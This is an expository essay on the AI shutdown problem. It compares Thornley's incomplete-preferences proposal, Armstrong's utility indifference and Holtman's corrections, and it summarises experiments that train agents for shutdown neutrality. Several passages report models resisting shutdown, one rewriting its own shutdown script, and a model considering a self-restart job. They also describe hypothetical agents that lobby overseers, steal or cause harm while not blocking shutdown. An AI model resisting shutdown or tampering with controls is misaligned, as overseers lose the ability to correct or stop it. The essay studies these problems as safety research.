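# Incomplete preferences and rival solutions to the AI shutdown problem

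## The shutdown problem and what a solution must do

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that does useful work and that people can still turn off. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that writes and tests software or a robot that fetches things. Most machines pose no such problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about its off switch and no way of reaching it, so whether it stops depends only on the people running it. The problem arises with agents that understand their situation and can interfere with shutdown, for example by copying themselves to another server or talking an operator out of pressing the button.

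Researchers have proposed several solutions. Thornley wants to train agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. Stuart Armstrong, and later Koen Holtman, would adjust the agent's objective so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that is unsure what people want and so treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about their preferences. Max Harms would make accepting correction the agent's only goal.

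### Why shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal

An agent that has stopped running can do nothing more towards its goal, so staying on is useful for nearly any goal. Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume that the agent fears death. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) puts it in terms of utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. For almost any utility function, the agent scores higher by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. By the same reasoning, it has an incentive to deceive programmers who mean to change the function.

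Almost any goal can give an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, but Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals at once, and respect for people's wishes may be among them. Staying on can then serve one goal and conflict with another, and the outcome depends on how the agent weighs them. This seems right, so the argument shows that the agent has some incentive to avoid shutdown, but not that it will act on it. Still, a designer who can't check what goals an agent has picked up in training has reason to worry about that incentive.

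The obvious fix is to pay the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues show why this is harder than it looks, using a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Some made-up numbers bring out the point. Suppose the ordinary task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can also tamper, at a cost of 1 to the task, and so bring the chance of a press down to 10% or up to 90%. Let *c* be the payoff for shutting down after a press. The agent's three options are then worth:

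- leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*
- preventing a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*
- causing a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × *c*

The agent does best by preventing the button press if *c* is below 7.75, and by causing it if *c* is above 10.25. Between those values it leaves the button alone, but only because tampering lowers its payoff. If tampering carried no penalty, the safe range would shrink to the single value *c* = 10. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent resists shutdown when the payoff for it is too low and seeks shutdown when the payoff is too high.

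An agent that seeks shutdown but cannot reach the button itself might do something alarming on purpose so that the programmers press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), however, argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that this manipulation problem is not so serious, and that an agent whose goal is its own shutdown is a promising design.

### What counts as a solution

Thornley asks for an agent that meets three conditions:

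1. It shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues goals competently.

Soares and colleagues were after something wider, which they call corrigibility: cooperation with whatever the agent's creators regard as a correction. Their conditions are:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
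2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself, and it creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

The same paper has a second list, of five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button, and people who cite the paper often mean this list. Nayebi (2026) restates it as a definition of corrigibility. The function must make the agent shut down when the button is pressed, give it no incentive to prevent a press, give it no incentive to cause one, let it build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise make it maximize its normal goal. Thornley's three conditions cover all of these except the requirement about new agents, which they cover in part because Thornley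 counts building copies that ignore the button as a way of preventing shutdown.

So an agent could pass Thornley's test and still refuse a change to its goals or leave a broken button unrepaired. Thornley accepts this and aims only at the shorter list. Armstrong's and Holtman's constructions address the five requirements on a utility function, while Harms aims for corrigibility as a whole. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addresses the narrower question of when a robot will let a human switch it off. Thorstad drops a different item from the list, the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to do terrible damage perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

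### The knife edge

Thornley's main result concerns preferences over trajectories. A trajectory is a possible sequence of the agent's states and actions, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines preferences by the agent's choices, regardless of what goes on inside it. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

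An agent can lack a preference between two options either by being indifferent or by having a preferential gap, and the whole proposal depends on the difference. Suppose someone choosing between pistachio and mint ice cream sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. The shop then adds chocolate chips to the mint, which this person always chooses over plain mint. If they now pick mint with chips over pistachio every time, they were indifferent between the original flavours, so any improvement to one would have decided the choice. If they still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chips, they have a preferential gap. Preferences are complete if they contain no gaps.

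Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, its preferences are complete, and it lacks a preference between some short trajectory and some long one.

1. Complete preferences have no gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between the two.
2. Improve the long trajectory slightly, by one extra fact. The agent prefers the improved version to the original.
3. The original was level with the short trajectory, so the agent also prefers the improved version to the short trajectory.
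4. It now has a reason to make the long trajectory more likely, which means keeping people from pressing the button.

Improving the short trajectory instead gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed. The agent is neutral only if it values the two trajectories exactly equally. This will rarely be true of a useful agent, because being useful requires distinguishing better from worse ways of spending the same amount of time. Thornley considers an agent that can discover between zero and five facts on either a short or a long trajectory, and that always prefers more facts at a given length. There are 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them.

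*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches the same conclusion from the behaviour people want. It argues that the agent should spend resources to turn a poor outcome into a good one while the button stays unpressed, but should spend nothing to switch between either of those outcomes and one in which someone presses the button. No complete ranking allows this, because it would have to rank the pressed outcome equal to both the good outcome and the poor one, while also ranking the good one above the poor one.

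This is the Second of three theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper. The First Theorem adds that the agent will act on its preference, which doesn't follow from the Second alone. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Given the assumptions in the table, it reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and to cause one if it prefers the pressed outcome.

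| Assumption | What it means | Theorem | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | All three | Armstrong |
| Transitivity | An agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z | All three | Nobody |
| Completeness | No preferential gaps | Second, Third | Thornley |
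| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | First | Nobody |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Tampering as such makes no difference to the agent, only its results do | First | Harms (nearest fit) |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two lotteries that tie changes nothing | First | Nobody |
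| Better Chances | Preferring X to Y goes with preferring a higher chance of X rather than Y | First | Nobody |
| Pareto Indifference | Trajectories with the same results at each timestep and the same time of shutdown tie | Third | Nobody |

The entry for Armstrong follows Thornley, who says the correcting term in Armstrong's utility function varies to keep the agent indifferent to the button. Holtman's work takes a similar approach. Thornley doesn't discuss Harms here, but an agent whose only goal is corrigibility would presumably care about button tampering in itself. The off-switch game is not in the table because it gets around the theorems without violating any of their assumptions. In Thorstad's account, an agent that is asked to stop learns that continuing is probably a bad idea, so it comes to prefer that the button be pressed just when people want it to.

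The Third Theorem shows that patient agents are willing to make sacrifices to manipulate the shutdown button, so the sacrifice required may not deter them as it did in the middle band of the numerical example. A useful agent should be patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next timestep. If it places no value on staying on for one more timestep without discovering anything, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, and patience is a large part of what makes agents useful.

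Thorstad objects that the theorems describe agents that have been given no instructions. A dog prefers eating what it has found in the street to not eating it, but still drops it on command. An agent that cares about people's wishes may likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. This is a fair objection to using the theorems to predict that AI systems will resist shutdown. But the theorems still show that an agent certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one assumption or have the right preference at the right time.

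### Do existing models resist shutdown?

Some language models resist shutdown in some tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, whose results Thorstad summarizes, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through the series, it received a message that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to comply with shutdown. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

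Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models were simply unsure which order to follow. They rebuilt the test with a stricter measure that counted anything other than immediately running the command as non-compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs at first, in 84% after a warning that it must allow shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs once the researchers clarified in the prompt that shutdown took precedence over the maths and told the model how to proceed. Compliance stayed at 100% when they added that a newer model would replace it. The same prompts eliminated non-compliance in o3 and o4-mini.

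So these models probably have no strong drive to survive, but the coffee argument doesn't depend on one. As a commenter replied under the post, an agent that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what the theory describes, and the clarified prompts show only that explicit instructions outweighed that reasoning. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

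Newer models do better, though not perfectly. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and let the model check a signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across seven models and 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of trials on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of trials on recorded conversations with real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Models that didn't comply commonly said they were suspicious of the request, but some confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, often saying that the task came first.

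Biyani and colleagues tested only the first of Thornley's conditions. A model that had talked its operator out of ever sending the request would have scored as fully compliant. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an audit of tampering that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. In 40% of the relevant tests, V4 Pro without added guardrails rewrote the script meant to shut it down. In ShutdownMod's main runs, the same model failed to comply in at most 8.5% of cases. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a low rate of non-compliance can't replace a test of whether a model tries to prevent shutdown.

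All of this comes from staged situations. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, rightly cautions that such experiments show what is possible, not what is common. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI disclosure, describes a milder case from actual use. According to the report, a model working as a research assistant read in a chat that its instance was about to go down, considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, and dropped the idea. Instead, it left handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new set-up. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not class this as misalignment, but said that preparing for shutdown could make other failures worse.

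### Questions for any proposal

Anyone proposing a solution has to say what it assumes about the agent's goal. A method that works only for agents that already care about what people want gives no protection in the case that worries Thornley most, where training has gone wrong and nobody has noticed.

Developers need to be able to train the property into a real system and check that it is there. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that many of the proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. The property can also make an agent less useful, because an agent that never tries to prolong its own operation will sometimes pass up work that its owners would have liked it to finish. Thorstad thinks this loss can be very large.

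Thornley objects that simply training agents not to tamper with the shutdown button may only partly succeed. An agent punished for blocking the button may learn to avoid the particular tricks that came up in training, rather than tampering in general. Or it may learn a real aversion to tampering that is too weak to stop it when an unusually good opportunity arises.

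## Incomplete preferences: agents that are neutral about when they are shut down

Thornley would rather train for something simpler than an aversion to tampering. Whether an act counts as tampering depends on what people want: an agent that keeps itself running by threatening its user is resisting shutdown, while one that keeps itself running by doing good work is not. The length of a trajectory involves no such judgement. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), therefore concerns only length:

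1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about making paperclips. If it satisfies POST, it ranks short trajectories by their paperclips and does the same for long trajectories, but it has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. Given a choice between one paperclip with early shutdown and a million with late shutdown, it picks at random. In the ice cream example, adding enough raisins to the mint would eventually create a preference for pistachio. For this agent, no improvement or worsening of either trajectory creates a preference between them, so the knife edge disappears. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to align the agent and to make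 it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

One objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, ending up worse off. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the worry is that a capable agent would complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and keep to it, for instance by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect present choices, but for an engineer it is enough that training produces agents that do so.

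### From POST to allowing shutdown

If an agent treated a shutdown command as a choice between a short and a long trajectory, and chose at random, it would sometimes resist. Thornley answers that competent agents outside training never face such a choice. Resistance can fail, and operators can change their minds, so every option is a lottery with some chance of each length.

Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, allowing shutdown might mean a 99% chance of stopping now and a 1% chance of stopping later, while resisting might reverse those figures. The two options would still be same-length lotteries. A competent agent won't give any length a probability of zero, because no evidence could then raise that probability, and the agent would bet any sum against that length.

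The argument then runs as follows:

1. POST extends to lotteries, so the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Thornley derives this from POST and three further conditions that capable agents should meet.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. Someone with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the spin.
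3. Neutrality follows: the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, take two same-length lotteries X and Y. If X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. For each way of resisting, there is then a way of allowing shutdown that is no worse at any length and better at some.
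5. An agent that never picks an option when it prefers another available one will therefore not resist.

The argument depends heavily on step 2. Thornley expects ordinary training to instil it. In his example, a coffee-fetching agent wastes its user's money by bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand of two identical cups, so training will discourage the bribe. This prediction about what agents learn is plausible, but it has to be tested in experiments.

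Here is how Neutrality applies to the paperclip agent. Resisting costs it one paperclip now but makes a second timestep much more likely.

| Option | Total if shutdown comes after one timestep | Total if shutdown comes after two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

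An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips in expectation and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 on the short trajectory, and 3 rather than 2 on the long one, so the neutral agent allows it. Resisting has the higher expected total only because it makes the long trajectory more likely, and the neutral agent gives no weight to that.

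Thornley admits that step 4 sometimes fails. The agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. The remedy is to have several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Suppose instead that surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it is powerful, and that it would then expect to make 10 paperclips in the second timestep instead of 2. Resisting is now worse on the short trajectory (0 against 1) but better on the long one (10 against 3), and Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, this raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. But Thornley stipulates that figure,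 and a feeble attempt might be enough against a badly protected button. Neutral agents may also manage the news, arranging in advance to avoid shutdown after good news or to seek it after bad news. Agents built on utility indifference have the same fault.

### Neutrality+ and useful work

Neutrality leaves many ordinary decisions open. Suppose an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can either make $1 now (Exploit), or make nothing now and $3 at the next timestep if it is still running (Invest). Exploit earns more if shutdown comes early and Invest earns more if it comes late, so Neutrality gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other, even if early shutdown has only a 1% chance.

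Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. It says that the agent chooses lottery X over a same-length lottery Y whenever

*u*₁(X₁) + *u*₂(X₂) + … > *u*₁(Y₁) + *u*₂(Y₂) + …

Here X₁ is what X offers given that the trajectory has length 1, and *u*₁ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that trajectory length under X, but the neutral agent leaves those probabilities out. Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the neutral agent invests.

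The sum makes sense only if utilities at different lengths share a scale. Developers set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between certain even-odds lotteries, such as one that adds a dollar on the short trajectory and one that adds it on the long trajectory. They could also make a dollar count half as much at one length, in which case the agent would act as if that length were half as likely.

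The common scale also explains how Neutrality+ follows from Neutrality:

1. Neutrality ranks Invest, worth 0 on the short trajectory and 3 on the long one, above an even-odds lottery worth 0 and 2.6.
2. The agent is indifferent to moving 1.3 units of utility from the long trajectory to the short one, which makes that lottery worth 1.3 on each.
3. Neutrality ranks the adjusted lottery above Exploit, which is worth 1 on each.
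4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

The resulting agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save and make plans, but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive. The agent doesn't have to believe anything false to behave this way, because it can know that it could affect when shutdown comes and still not care about the timing.

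Under Neutrality+, an agent ranks any two same-length lotteries by comparing their sums, and is indifferent when the sums are equal. If competent agents face only same-length lotteries in deployment, their preferences over the options they face there are complete. Their preferences are incomplete between options of different lengths, which developers present in training to teach the agent to ignore how likely each length is. Thornley used to call the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, but dropped the name partly because it obscured the point that preferences could be complete in deployment.

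A neutral robot will still take care in traffic. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so being wrecked by a car does not count as shutdown. Suppose the signal will come at the fifth timestep whatever the robot does. Crossing a busy road at once would give the robot an even chance of 4 units of utility or none, for an average of 2. Waiting for a gap guarantees 3 units, so the robot waits.

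### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. To get random choices between lengths, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times and can't tell one round from another. In each round, it earns a reward for doing well, which the trainers multiply by

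λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*)

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the round, *N* is how often the agent has already chosen the present length, and *k* is how many lengths are available. The fraction (*i* − 1)/*k* is how often the agent would have chosen that length by now if it had spread its choices evenly.

Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the multiplier is 0.81 for the long trajectory and about 1.23 for the short one. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between the lengths, but this agent can't remember them. Thornley and colleagues prove that its optimal policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then do as well as possible at that length, provided the trainers also divide the reward by the most the agent could have earned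 at the chosen length.

They tested the method in gridworlds, simple mazes in which an agent collects coins. In the main example, the game lasted four timesteps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same game length, to 1, for choosing the two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the fraction of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

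Cullen and colleagues extended the work to neural networks. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in mazes the agents had not seen. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training prompt described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result on both a short and a long trajectory.

| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
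|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze agent | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Neural network, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The neural networks trained with DReST were more useful than ordinarily trained ones in new mazes, but less useful in the training mazes. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept them from overfitting. Trainers may not always know the most that an agent could earn at each length, so Thornley and colleagues also tried training without dividing the reward by that maximum. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times the reward of the other. A score of 0.5 is not very neutral, though, since an agent with that score chooses one length about 89% of the time.

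These scores measure POST, but Thornley's argument depends on Neutrality, so Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models choices between lotteries. In one prompt, the model was to draft a mayor's speech. If it left the shutdown odds alone, it had a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of a late one with a score of 9. It could instead change the odds to 30% and 70%, but this would lower the score by one point in either case. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent wouldn't interfere.

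Across 500 such prompts, training reduced the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which interfering was the most likely answer fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. These results support step 2 of the argument, since the models had trained only on choices between trajectories. But a neutral agent would never interfere, so the models' behavior still falls well short of neutrality.

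Llama also became less likely to interfere when interfering would have improved its score at both lengths, even though Neutrality requires it to interfere in that case. It may have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown settings alone". In an earlier version of the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, a smaller model that could prolong its run by influencing a human overseer did so in 91% of cases with ordinary training and in 47% with DReST.

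Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could add DReST to their existing training environments by giving agents a visible way to stop early or ask for more time. Much of the case for the proposal depends on whether POST would hold up outside training better than a trained aversion to resisting shutdown, a question they leave to later work.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger. The dodger reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay, whether or not they go to jail, but overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent likewise does its best at each run length but ignores that it could make a longer run more likely. In Thorstad's example, a maze agent has two timesteps, or five if it presses a button. An agent trained with DReST presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers, so there is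 no limit to how many coins it can miss out on.

The usefulness scores don't reflect this loss. In Cullen and colleagues' policy memo prompt, the best short result scores 7 and the best long result scores 10. A perfectly neutral model averages 8.5 but still gets the maximum usefulness score of 1.0. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

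Thornley had already answered a related objection, that the neutral agent misuses dominance reasoning (choosing whatever is best in every possible case). The standard example of such misuse is a car owner who refuses to pay a shady character $10 for protection because the money would be wasted whether or not someone smashed the windscreen. This is a mistake because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely, and the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save $10 and lose it. Thornley points out that the neutral agent has no corresponding preference. It does not prefer two paperclips on a long trajectory to one on a short trajectory, so it loses nothing as judged by its own preferences.

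That shows the agent is not irrational, but Thorstad objects to its performance, and the agent's owner does prefer two paperclips to one. The objection also applies to deployed agents, which choose between lotteries instead of picking a length at random. If the second timestep in the Allow or Resist example were worth 1,000 paperclips instead of 2, allowing shutdown would yield 101 paperclips on average and resisting would yield 900, but the neutral agent would still allow it.

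So Thorstad is right that the loss has no upper limit. In practice, owners can avoid much of it by not shutting down an agent that is doing valuable work. The remaining loss comes from mistaken shutdowns and from time limits that owners would have extended if the agent had made a little effort to ask.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, which proposes rewarding agents as if they could refuse changes without penalty, Hudson (2026) objects that Thornley's agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The choice between Exploit and Invest could illustrate this. Suppose a command has arrived and the agent has only a 1% chance of reaching the next timestep. Exploit is worth $1 on average and Invest 3 cents, but a neutral agent that gives the two lengths equal weight still invests.

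Developers could give early shutdown more weight, as Thornley's method allows, but a weighting fixed in training won't change when a shutdown command arrives. The agent still won't sacrifice anything to keep running after the command. However, it may use its remaining time on plans that matter only if it keeps running, when its owners would rather it saved its work.

Thornley concedes that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make another $100 either way if it is still running at the next timestep. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly but only a 1% chance if it steals, so working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing makes more money whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101).

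Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about the law as well. Developers would have to get POST right the first time, but could correct everything else by trial and error. It helps that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it has done if the only benefit is to delay shutdown. The answer works well for theft, which people can notice and reverse, but is much weaker for damage that nobody can undo.

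Max Harms similarly argues that an agent that wants paperclips might burn the biosphere for fuel without ever trying to prevent shutdown, and that its factories might withstand bombs simply because the best designs are sturdy. Having several shutdown mechanisms makes it less likely that the agent will block them all by accident, but it doesn't help if the damage comes before anyone uses them.

Harms also doubts that the agent departs from expected utility maximization. If outcomes include the agent's history, such as which options it has turned down, an agent that follows a plan to avoid money pumps can be described as maximizing expected utility over histories. Thornley replied that this is true of any agent, given rich enough outcomes, so it doesn't help predict what a particular agent will do. For example, an agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and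 chocolate for vanilla is wasting its money if it cares only about flavours, but not if it values that sequence of trades.

Thornley has the stronger argument here, because the proposal depends only on whether the agent gives anything up to influence when it is shut down, and redescribing the agent doesn't change whether it does. Thornley also suggested combining the two approaches. POST leaves open what the agent should prefer among trajectories of the same length, so developers could try to train it to prefer those in which it is corrigible in Harms's sense.

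## Armstrong's utility indifference and Holtman's utility functions

A fixed payoff for shutdown leads to the knife edge, because the agent tampers with the button unless the payoff is just right. Stuart Armstrong's answer, in a 2010 technical report called *Utility indifference*, was to let the payoff adjust itself. Write *N* for the agent's normal utility, *S* for its utility from shutting down, and θ for a compensating term. The agent then maximizes *U*, where

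- *U* = *N* if nobody presses the button
- *U* = *S* + θ if someone does
- θ = E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press]

E[*N* | no press] is the normal utility the agent expects given that nobody presses the button, and it depends on what the agent has done so far. The second part of θ cancels the utility the agent would get from shutting down. The first part replaces it with what the agent would have expected without a press, so the two branches always have the same expected utility.

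In the earlier numerical example, the task was worth 10 and the chance of a press was one half. Tampering lowered the task's value by 1 and moved that chance to 10% or 90%. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 in itself. If the agent leaves the button alone, θ is 10 and its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. If it tampers, the task is worth 9, so θ falls to 9. Preventing a press is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9, and causing one is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9. The chance of a press no longer affects expected utility, so the agent won't give up any of the task's value to change it. If tampering didn't lower the task's value, all three options would be worth 10 and the agent might choose any of them.

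### From a single button to changes of goal

In 2015, Soares, Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea against their five requirements. They found that the agent had no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working or to make sure that any agents it built would also shut down. They concluded that the problem remained wide open.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extended the method to agents that act over many timesteps and switch from one goal to another. Shutdown is the special case in which the new goal is to shut down. At the moment of the switch, the agent receives a one-off corrective reward

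*C* = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*R*′)

where *V*\*(*R*) is the most it could have expected under the old goal, and *V*(*R*′) is what it now expects under the new one, given how it will behave. They prove that such an agent pursues the old goal as well as possible until the switch, and the new goal as well as possible afterwards.

In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. A robot rewarded for both jobs gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. It earns an average of 0.99 per guest this way, compared with about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. The corrective reward cancels what it would gain at the bar from the extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging guests by how old they look.

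Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how an agent can act as if something were impossible without believing that it is. Suppose an agent receives the same reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it bets. It will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent certain of tails, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. They prove that the same method works for any event whose probability the agent can't affect.

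### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 timesteps. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses it 2 points after that. Electric cars always earn 1 point. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after the sixth timestep. In each timestep, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. When its lobbying was powerful enough, nobody pressed the button during the factory's lifetime.

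Holtman first tried to fix this by changing the reward for electric cars after a press. At 1.5 points per car the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. It left the timing alone only at 2, which is the knife edge again. Holtman then added a correction that the agent computes for itself at the moment of the press:

*f* = *V*(*N*) − *V*(*S*)

Here *V*(*N*) is what the agent could have earned from then on under its normal reward, and *V*(*S*) is the most it can earn under its post-press reward. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any tested level of lobbying power. It built petrol cars until the button press and electric cars afterwards.

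Holtman's approach closely resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, but it subtracts a different amount. Armstrong and O'Rourke subtract the reward the agent will actually receive under the new goal, so the agent neither gains nor loses, however badly it does after the switch. They admit that the agent could delete the corrective reward without gaining or losing anything. Holtman subtracts the most the agent could receive. An agent that let the goal it adopts after the button press be changed would receive less than that and lose the difference, so it has a reason to protect that goal.

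Holtman uses this to argue that the failure in 2015 was partly due to the model. Soares and colleagues placed the agent's utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing could alter it, so the agent had no reason to use resources to protect it, including the part that makes the agent shut down. Holtman places the reward function inside the world, where the agent or something else might change it, so the agent has a reason to preserve it.

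Holtman proves that the corrected agent behaves exactly like an agent with only the normal reward before the button is pressed, and exactly like one with only the post-press reward afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent succeeds in preserving its reward function, that rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent has, and that nothing else in the world reacts to which one it has. The last assumption can hold only approximately, but Holtman also gives a more complex design that doesn't need it.

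The assumption that the agent preserves its reward function is the most demanding. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function, it takes an offer of about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. But too large a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely dangers, such as meteorites, and give in to threats that aren't very credible.

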